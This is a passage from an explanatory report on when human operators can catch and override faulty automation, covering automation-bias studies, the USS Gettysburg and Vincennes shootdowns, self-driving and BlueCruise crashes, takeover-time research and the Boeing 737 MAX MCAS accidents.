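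Doctors using chatbots show a smaller effect. In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor received six written cases with a language model's advice, which they could ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, and the others averaged 85%. Because the comparison group had correct advice, the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. A third group with no advice would have separated the two.

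The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct any error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. The participants were not trained operators with lives at stake, but in many control rooms it is also easier to agree with the computer than to overrule it.

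### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet moments after its two airmen ejected, and the second narrowly missed. Gettysburg was running air defence for the carrier's strike group, and its crew believed they were shooting at cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed force in Yemen.

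They had some reason to expect cruise missiles. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the strike group had attacked Houthi targets that evening, and that its ships and aircraft then spent several hours fending off missiles and drones. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said two cruise missiles and two attack drones were shot down.

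The crew had several possible ways to tell a returning fighter from a missile. Besides IFF, there was Link 16, a data network over which aircraft automatically report who and where they are. The ship had its own radar, and an E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft was flying overhead. The crew could also have known from the plan when to expect the jets. The Navy's investigation, as quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, by Air Force Times and in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), shows trouble with every one of them:

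| Evidence | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults, including out-of-date returns on the display |
| Link 16 | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening |
| Ship's radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| E-2D Hawkeye | Radar fault |
| Flight plan | The watch team did not understand when aircraft would leave and return |

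Gettysburg had sailed with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the strike. A joint exercise before the deployment had shrunk from ten days to two because the Navy lacked a refuelling ship. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. Gettysburg's captain called his superiors to voice concern and later told investigators that the reassignment had surprised him.

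As the jets flew back, the watch changed in the combat information center, from which the crew fought the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the incoming operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Some radio calls went unacknowledged, and people aboard believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two fighters appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team took them for missiles. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. As in the broken-receiver calculation above, the crew treated the lack of a friendly signal as evidence that the aircraft were not friendly.

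Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT. The crew of the first jet watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. A minute later, the crew of the second jet saw the explosion and another missile coming. The pilot lit the afterburners and held off ejecting for a moment, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. Gettysburg was also tracking a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

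Almost at once, at 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, who could halt an engagement on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of firing. Both missiles had left within about a minute, so most of that delay made no difference to the two jets, but it left the third exposed. Investigators also thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

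### Whether the Gettysburg's crew had the means

The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up until the person in charge listens. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

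This is strong evidence that the operators had some way to avoid the shots. The screens showed the jets as "unknown", so it was people who judged them to be missiles. Investigators listed "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly, and some people aboard knew about the faults in IFF and Link 16. If the outgoing watch had told the incoming one that the IFF was unreliable, the lack of an IFF reply would have been much weaker evidence of a threat.

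But the finding concerns watchstanders across a whole strike group, and the captain had to decide using only the information that reached him. The same investigators found that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that some of the earlier decisions that constrained him were beyond his control. They also knew in hindsight which pieces of information mattered.

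The software may be more to blame than the finding suggests. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this kind,
gave his account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the investigation came out. Citing unnamed sources, he wrote that one program in the ship's Aegis combat system handled IFF replies, Link 16 reports and electronic-warfare reports, and sometimes delayed all three. He wrote that one operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck. The missile system should also have refused to fire at an aircraft that gave a valid encrypted IFF reply, but that safeguard worked only if the reply arrived.

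If Eyer is right, three sources that looked independent shared a single point of failure, which an analyst would have found by tracing each source back to its origin. His account is not an official finding, but it has partial support. A senior Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Even if Eyer is right, a spoken warning might have prevented the shots.

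On balance, the strike group had the evidence that the software was wrong, but most of it did not reach the captain. An analyst who asked only whether the information existed somewhere would have judged the Gettysburg safe. The analyst has to check what evidence reaches the person who makes the decision, and should give less weight to evidence that depends on a junior colleague interrupting than to evidence on the screen.

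### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The crew of the Vincennes, another Aegis cruiser, had much better evidence on the screen. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The captain believed the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving to attack.

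Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed that when the captain fired, the airliner was climbing through about 12,000 feet at about 380 knots and sending a civilian IFF code. Crew members had reported that it was descending and speeding up, and one had reported a military code. Fogarty thought this operator had probably picked up the code from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because he had not moved his IFF equipment's range setting to follow the airliner. Fogarty attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect.

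The crew of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had much of the same data, and its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat. This suggests that the data were usable, at least by someone under less pressure.

However, the display made it hard to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The large screens showed its position but not its altitude, which operators had to read from a small panel of numbers, remember, and compare with the next reading. Some later analysts have also suggested that the system had reassigned the airliner's original track number to a different aircraft that was descending, so anyone who entered the old number would have seen correct data for the wrong plane. Fogarty did not adopt this explanation, which would make the crew's error look far more understandable.

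The Navy responded with a long research programme on training and decision aids. Vincennes shows that operators need independent evidence to tell that the software is wrong, but that this evidence may not be enough. An advance assessment of operators should give a correct indication less than full marks if interpreting it takes memory and arithmetic.

### Needless intervention in Punggol

An operator can also fail by overriding software that is right. On 17 January 2026, a self-driving shuttle was on a test run in Punggol, Singapore, with a safety officer but no passengers on board. When the shuttle began to change lanes, the safety officer saw no obvious reason for it and took manual control, but could not complete the manoeuvre in time. The shuttle hit a road divider. Nobody was hurt.

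Singapore's Land Transport Authority attributed the collision to the officer's manual intervention, according to CNA's *Punggol self-driving car accident a result of manual intervention*. The regulator found that the shuttle had detected an object and "correctly" begun to change lanes as a precaution, and a simulation indicated that it would probably have finished the manoeuvre safely. The regulator said the object was not on the road, but ComfortDelGro, the operating company, had earlier said it was. The regulator reviewed the accident with the company, and a simulation can show only what would probably have happened. Still, the basic account is plausible, and the officer reacted reasonably given what they could see.

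A simple rule shows how hard the officer's choice was. Let q be the chance that the software is wrong, given what the operator can see. Let B be the harm that stepping in prevents if the software is wrong, and C the harm that it causes if the software is right. Stepping in reduces the expected harm when

q > C / (B + C).

If B is nine times C, the operator should step in whenever the software has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a rushed takeover is dangerous enough that B and C are equal, the threshold rises to 50%. Telling operators to take over whenever they are in doubt makes sense only if taking over is nearly harmless.

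To estimate q, the safety officer needed to know how often the shuttle changed lanes for good reasons that a person on board could not see. The regulator similarly stressed the familiarisation phase, in which safety officers learn how the vehicles behave before any passengers board. A screen that marked the detected object and the planned path might have helped more quickly. It would have relied on the software's own reading, so it could not have shown whether the object was real, but the officer would have known where to look.

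## Comparing the time available with the time an operator needs

An operator may have good evidence that the software is wrong and still get it too late. To check for this, an analyst draws up a time budget, which sets the time available against the time required. It follows the failure through seven points:

- the fault begins;
- its first usable sign appears;
- the operator notices the sign;
- the operator works out what it means;
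- the operator chooses a response;
- the operator carries it out;
- the response takes effect.

An operator can respond to a fault only after its first usable sign appears. In Bainbridge's example of the leaking tank, a leak that began hours earlier may leave the operator only minutes. An analyst who counts from the start of the leak will overstate the time available by hours.

Skill mainly shortens the time an operator takes to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do. An experienced operator knows where to look, recognises a pattern that a beginner would have to reason out, and may have a response ready. But experience doesn't make an alarm sound earlier, a valve open faster or a heavy ship respond to its rudder sooner. An expert can sometimes notice a problem before a late alarm sounds, but only if there is some other sign of it.

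The analyst may either add the delay before the response takes effect to the time required or subtract it from the time available. Doing both counts the delay twice, and leaving it out can make it seem that the operator has plenty of time when there is too little to succeed.

### A car closing on a stopped vehicle

Suppose a car is driving itself along a dry motorway at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) and a broken-down car is stopped in its lane. The software misclassifies the stopped car as roadside clutter and gives no warning. The driver could first see the stopped car from 250 metres away, 8.0 seconds before impact at that speed.

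Braking uses up part of this. At a firm 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 70 metres to stop. Stopping takes 4.5 seconds, but the car would have covered the same 70 metres in 2.2 seconds at its original speed. The budget should include the 2.2 seconds, because the 8.0 seconds also assume a constant speed. The driver therefore avoids the collision by braking if

D / v > r + v / (2a),

where D is the distance at which the stopped car first comes into view, v is the speed, a is the deceleration, and r is the time from that first view to full braking. The table compares a driver who is watching the road with one who has just looked down at a screen for five seconds. The times for the human stages are assumptions for illustration.

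| Stage | Watching the road | Looking at a screen | Can skill shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking elsewhere | 0 s | 5.0 s | Only through better watching |
| Noticing the car and seeing that it is stationary | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | Partly |
| Deciding to brake | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | Yes |
| Moving a foot to the pedal | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | Slightly |
| Brake pressure building up | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | No |
| Slowing to a stop | 2.2 s | 2.2 s | No |
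| Time required | 5.0 s | 10.0 s | |
| Time available | 8.0 s | 8.0 s | |

The driver who is watching the road stops with about three seconds to spare. The other driver reaches full braking 0.2 seconds before impact and hits the stopped car at about 67 mph. Those three seconds are also the longest a driver can look away on this road and still stop in time, and moving the foot to the brake faster would add a fraction of a second at most.

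Now suppose that the car does have a collision alarm, but it sounds two seconds before impact. Braking alone takes longer than that, so even a driver who braked fully the instant it sounded would hit the other car at about 23 mph. Swerving can need less room than stopping, but the driver has to know that the next lane is empty, and a hard swerve at motorway speed can cause a different crash.

### How long drivers take in experiments

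Driving researchers have extensively measured takeover time, the interval between a request to take over (or the appearance of a hazard) and the driver's first intervention. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. Across 520 groups and conditions, the mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. This standard deviation measures variation between group means, not between individual drivers.

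The mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Near the bottom of the range, participants who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign did so in 0.87 seconds. At the top, participants had a 60-second countdown and saw no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues draw on an older distinction between how fast drivers can intervene and how fast they want to. The means averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when urgency was low. A mean takeover time therefore partly reflects how much time the experimenter offered, and a long one is not necessarily a bad sign. In a later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang (2025) draws the same conclusion from the meta-analysis and adds that drivers with more time also generally perform the takeover better.

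Some studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of cause and effect:

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Visual request only, instead of a sound | 1.41 s longer |
| No request at all | 0.58 s longer |
| Hands-free visual task, such as reading a fixed screen | 0.29 s longer |
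| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |

The results for closed eyes and for visual requests each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the rest. The modest penalty for having no request probably understates the danger, because it is based only on drivers who noticed the hazard and responded.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means, which can be used to estimate the combined effect of adverse conditions. The mean takeover time is 2.15 seconds in the baseline case, an urgent situation with an audible request and a hands-free visual task. A handheld device multiplies this by 1.26, a request without sound by 1.24, and the need to allow for other traffic by 1.20. With all three, the mean is about 4.0 seconds. It would be longer still for a driver's first takeover, which the model does not account for.

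### The slowest drivers and the badly prepared

A system can have a good average takeover time and still be dangerous. Suppose 95 out of 100 drivers take over in 2 seconds, while five are absorbed in their phones and take 12. The mean is 2.5 seconds, but if a hazard allows 6 seconds, those five drivers crash. With another system, all 100 drivers take 4 seconds, so the mean is longer but nobody crashes.

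The published averages also exclude participants who never reacted, because they had no takeover time to record, even though these are the people who would crash on a real road. Most of the studies tested each participant in several conditions, and people respond faster after they have experienced one takeover. A motorist whose car has driven faultlessly for a year has had no such practice, and startle may delay the response further.

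For these reasons Zhang and colleagues decline to say what time budget would be safe. Two earlier reviews they discuss do give figures. According to one, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, 10 seconds seems adequate. Both figures are useful as warnings against shorter budgets, but neither guarantees that the slowest drivers will take over in time. The mean and standard deviation of takeover times rise together (correlation 0.82), so anything that slows the typical driver is likely to make the slowest ones slower still. An analyst needs the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, which a comparison of averages does not supply.

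Stopping the clock at the first intervention also ignores whether that intervention was safe. Many of the experiments counted a takeover as complete when the driver had turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. By that standard, jerking the wheel towards an occupied lane counts as a fast, successful takeover. Several experiments found fast but dangerous responses, with severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a heavy mental workload. Drivers with more time checked their mirrors and settled into a proper driving position before they took control.

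Drivers can also put their hands back on the wheel before they understand the situation, especially if an alarm prompts them to hold it. The time budget should therefore include time to find out what is in the next lane, how fast it is moving and why the automation disengaged. Telling drivers where the hazard was did not reduce their average takeover time, but it might still help them choose the right response. A designer who judged the alert only by takeover time could discard it without checking for that benefit.

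### The BlueCruise crashes of 2024

Ford's BlueCruise system steers and controls speed, and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. Drivers must still watch the road and take over when the system fails. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), found that neither the drivers nor the cars had braked or steered to avoid the crashes.

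A design choice partly explains why the cars did not slow down. Above 65 mph, the cruise control did not respond to any vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. At long range, software can misclassify a sign or a bridge support as a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking. The owner's manual did not mention this limitation. The separate emergency braking system acted only at a confidence score of 5 out of 5. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, and the investigators could not tell whether the driver received it. In both crashes, the driver's first usable warning was effectively the sight of a stationary vehicle ahead.

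In San Antonio, on 24 February, the road was straight and lit, and the driver could have seen the stopped Honda from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed of about 75 mph. Allowing for braking at the rate assumed in the earlier example, he had about 9.5 seconds to notice and react. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.14 seconds in studies of systems like BlueCruise, whose drivers are supposed to watch the road throughout. This driver had more than four times as long but took no action.

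The driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. A camera that tracked his gaze had prompted alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. In the final five seconds he looked ahead for only about one second, and his last glance lasted 0.2 seconds. A glance that short was enough to restart the camera's five-second timer, so the software wrongly classed him as attentive until impact. He later told police that he had seen "a black thing".

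Glances like these slow a driver's response to hazards. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds before a possible collision, just as the driver looked back at the road. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and collided more often. A driver on a quiet highway at night also has little reason to expect a parked car in the middle lane, and people often miss hazards that are rare. In a laboratory experiment in which only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard, people who saw each scene briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

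The Philadelphia driver had less time. On 3 March she was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit for driving. She too had received an alert to look at the road, 26 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds the camera recorded her as looking ahead and attentive, but its photograph shows her holding what was probably a phone in line with the road.

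The road's curve and crest limited her view of the stopped cars to about 524 feet. At 71 mph that gave her 5.0 seconds, and braking would have used 2.3 of them, leaving 2.7 seconds to react. At 45 mph she would have had 7.9 seconds and braking would have used only 1.4, leaving 6.5. Speeding therefore cut her time to react by more than half. Another car swerved out of her lane shortly before the crash and may have hidden the stopped vehicles for part of those five seconds.

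The NTSB concluded that both drivers had enough time to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it. This is hard to dispute for San Antonio. For Philadelphia, it depends on the driver keeping to the speed limit, because at 71 mph even the watching driver in the earlier table, who needs 2.8 seconds to reach full braking, would have been slightly too late to stop. In San Antonio, another driver, who was not using cruise control, avoided the stopped vehicle with a quick lane change. In Philadelphia, the driver who swerved missed the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers. Two cases are too few to show that people driving for themselves usually do better, but they show that a driver could avoid the stopped vehicles.

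Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford responded that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is compatible with everything above, because the cars behaved as Ford had designed them to, and above 65 mph the design left it largely to the driver to respond to stationary vehicles.

The drivers were ordinary motorists, and one was drunk, so these crashes are evidence about supervision, not about what a trained test driver or an airline pilot could do in the same seconds. Counting the available time from when the hazard comes into view assumes that the operator is looking, and in both cars the software meant to check this got it wrong. The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish looking at the road from looking at something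 held in front of it.

### From seconds to hours

Ships can give their operators much more time. A vessel moving at 15 knots towards a stationary obstacle three nautical miles away will reach it in 12 minutes. If the ship needs four minutes to turn clear, the operator has eight minutes to notice, understand and decide. But if the software alerts the operator only when the obstacle is one nautical mile away, four minutes remain, and the turn leaves no time to understand the problem or decide what to do.

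The operator of a remotely supervised ship may be ashore, unable to see the view from the bridge or feel the ship move. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes two ways of arranging this work. A backup operator follows the navigational information and decides whether to take over, while a standby operator waits until the system asks. Both may command the ship equally quickly once they know what to do, but the standby operator must first find out where the ship is and what is around it. According to the review, unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Remote control of a road vehicle allows less time, because the remote operator has the same few seconds as a driver on board, minus the delay in the video link.

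In control rooms, understanding can take far longer than any physical action. The manual operators Bainbridge described allowed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for a plant that was running normally. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about one minute, and Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would counter an unwanted nose-down command within seconds. The engineers in the UK flight-planning failure had about four hours before the stored data ran out, but needed longer than that to clear the fault.

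Extra time also doesn't help a crew who have settled on the wrong explanation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators could have stopped the leak at any point by shutting a backup valve in the same line from the control room, but an indicator light led them to believe that the relief valve had closed. More than two hours passed before anyone shut the backup valve, and by then the reactor core was already being damaged.

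## Checking whether the operator has a control that prevents the harm

The operators at Three Mile Island at least had a valve that would have stopped the leak. Other operators notice a fault in time and then find that their controls do not stop it, or no longer do. To check for this, an analyst takes each control in turn and asks five questions. Suppose a car's accelerator has jammed open:

- Does a control exist that acts on this fault? The driver can brake, shift into neutral or switch off the engine.
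- Does the operator know about it? On many cars with a start button, the driver has to hold the button down for a few seconds to stop the engine on the move, and plenty of owners have never read that page of the manual.
- Does it work from the state already reached? Firm braking at the outset will usually stop the car. A driver who has dabbed at the pedal for a mile may have overheated the brakes.
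- Can the software undo it? If faulty software is holding the throttle open, the car speeds up again each time the driver releases the brake.
- Is stopping itself safe? Switching off the engine makes the steering heavy and may leave the car stationary in the middle lane.

One bad answer can make a control useless. In the UK flight-planning failure, engineers could reconnect the system, but the queue then sent the same plan again. The safety officer in Punggol had a working steering wheel but took hold of it partway through a lane change. The answers also depend on when the operator acts, because a control that works in the first few seconds of a fault may not work a minute later. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how much timing can matter.

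### Trim on the Boeing 737 MAX

A pilot can raise or lower an airliner's nose in two ways. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels at the back of the tailplane. Trimming moves the tailplane itself, also called the stabiliser, and leaves it there, so the pilot doesn't have to keep holding the column. On a 737, pilots trim with electric switches on the control column or by turning a large wheel beside the seat by hand.

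The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that the engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trimmed the nose down.

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps (the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing) were fully retracted, and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. A high reading from a single sensor was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the nose-down trim at any time with their trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. If a broken sensor keeps the reading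 high whatever the aircraft does, this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, activated as the aircraft left the runway. His airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. They trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again.

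The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS. They probably did not know why this helped, since few pilots had heard of MCAS then. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully reversed all but the last few of these movements, which they reversed only in part. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

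Partial corrections add up. If MCAS moves the stabiliser down by d units in each cycle and the pilot trims it back up by u units, then after n cycles

shortfall = n(d − u).

With 2.5 units down and 2.0 back up, five cycles leave the stabiliser 2.5 units too far nose-down.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 and crashed six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian report, gives a timed history. In the table, a lower stabiliser figure means more nose-down trim:

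| Time from first MCAS activation | Event | Stabiliser (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 77 s before | Left sensor fails, soon reading 74.5 degrees; stick shaker starts | 5.6 |
| 15 s before | Captain calls for flaps up | 4.6 |
| 0 s | MCAS trims down for 9 s | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 14 s | Captain trims up for 2 s | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 22 s | MCAS trims down for about 7 s | 2.3 to about 0.4 |
| 28 s | Captain begins 9 s of trimming up | about 0.4 to 2.3 |
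| 38 s | Crew switch off the electric trim | 2.3 |
| 43 s | MCAS sends another command, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 1 min 54 s | First officer tries the manual wheel and reports that it is not working | 2.3 |
| 3 min 11 s | Crew have switched the electric trim back on and trim up twice, briefly | 2.3 |
| 3 min 21 s | MCAS trims down for about 5 s | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 3 min 44 s | Recording ends | |

(The figure of 0.4 is an estimate from the recorded rate of movement.)

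The crew switched off the electric trim with two cutout switches. This stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the motor that the pilots' own trim switches used. The stabiliser stayed well nose-down, so the pilots had to hold the nose up with the column. They pulled with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms) for two and a half minutes.

### Why the manual wheel did not help

With the motor off, the crew could move the stabiliser only with the hand wheel. Air pressing on the tail makes the wheel stiffer as the aircraft speeds up and as the stabiliser gets further out of trim. *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737* (Magnis, 2020), a forum post that copies part of the investigators' interim report, describes tests on a Boeing rig. With the stabiliser in trim at 250 knots, testers could turn the wheel with one hand against a force of about 15 pounds. At 340 knots the force rose to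 21 pounds, and the effort affected their speech.

With the stabiliser 1.5 units out of trim at 340 knots, turning the wheel took between 30 and 40 pounds of force. Nobody could turn it with one hand, and they could barely turn it with two. The rig could not go further out of trim, but the Ethiopian aircraft was about 2.5 units out. Each unit takes 15 turns, so the first officer needed nearly 40 turns, and he could not get the wheel moving. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that in separate simulator trials the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots when the stabiliser was 2.5 or more units out of trim.

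The rig's wheel was also harder to turn at 340 knots than the one in a training simulator, so a pilot who had practised the procedure in the simulator would have expected the wheel to turn more easily. An old technique for freeing a stiff wheel is to relax the column, let the nose drop and wind the wheel while the load is off the tail. But this loses height, and the aircraft was only about 1,500 feet above the airfield when the crew used the cutout switches.

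Each of the crew's controls failed at least one of the five questions:

| Control | What it could do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Hold the nose up for a while | Did not stop MCAS, and became very heavy as the stabiliser moved |
| Electric trim switches | Stop and reverse the nose-down trim | MCAS could start again five seconds after release |
| Cutout switches | Stop MCAS completely | Left the stabiliser out of trim and disconnected the electric trim |
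| Manual wheel | Move the stabiliser without the motor | Too stiff at high speed and far out of trim |
| Flaps | Disable MCAS while extended | Pilots had no procedure for using them this way, and flaps have a speed limit |

An experienced pilot might have expected more from the column too. According to Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an engineering blog, pulling back on the column stopped runaway nose-down trim on Boeing airliners from the 707 onwards. Boeing bypassed this feature for MCAS. A pilot's natural reaction to a falling nose therefore no longer cut off the cause. (In its redesign of MCAS, Boeing limited the nose-down trim to an amount that pilots can overcome with the column.)

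Even so, two of these controls together could have saved the aircraft. The captain needed to hold the electric trim switches until the column felt light, then use the cutout switches before MCAS could act again. His nine seconds of trimming had moved the stabiliser by roughly 1.9 units. At that rate, another 12 seconds would have brought it close to trim. Using the cutout switches before then meant that he lost the trim motor while he still needed it.

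### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and so requires less protection in the design. The NTSB found that Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the activation and counter it with ordinary use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It found that Boeing also assumed pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and follow the procedures they had memorised.

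Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, not just the MAX, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. That guidance allowed manufacturers to treat heavy control forces after a failure as brief, because the pilot would immediately trim them away. The Ethiopian crew could not do so once they had switched off the motor.

Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, but they did not simulate the broken sensor that would cause this. The pilots therefore felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel spinning and the nose dropping, all of which pointed to the stabiliser. They had no stick shaker and no alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the real flights these warnings came first, and they suggested different problems,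 such as a stall or a faulty airspeed reading, each of which has its own procedure.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reassess the MAX, accounting for every alert that might accompany a failure, and require other manufacturers to do the same for their aircraft. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint FAA and industry study had called for similar improvements in 2002. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would (AINonline, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019).

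ThePrint reports that Boeing assumed pilots would recognise the failure within one second and react within three more, but on the Lion Air flight the day before the crash, the crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and halt MCAS. The two times aren't directly comparable, because Boeing's four seconds covered only the first reaction, and the crew had been countering MCAS with their trim switches well before they found the permanent remedy. A fairer comparison is with the accident flight, on which the crew took up to eight seconds to trim back up, twice the time Boeing assumed. At the rate MCAS moved the Ethiopian aircraft's stabiliser, four extra seconds would add about one unit of nose-down trim.

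### The dispute over the pilots

The NTSB criticised Boeing's assumptions but thought the Ethiopian crash was avoidable. In 2022 it told the Ethiopian investigators that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have let the crew recover, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The French investigation bureau, BEA, took a similar view in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, which lists inappropriate crew actions alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS.

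AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from the aircraft's MCAS, due to a false sensor reading, and called the MCAS activation unrecoverable. Indonesian investigators attributed the Lion Air 610 crash more broadly to design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to Euronews (2019).

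Those who think a well-trained crew would have coped point to the same Lion Air aircraft's flight the previous day. It had the same 20-degree sensor error, and the stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down and used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. He switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, then switched it off again and left it off. The crew flew on to their destination, trimming with the manual wheel.

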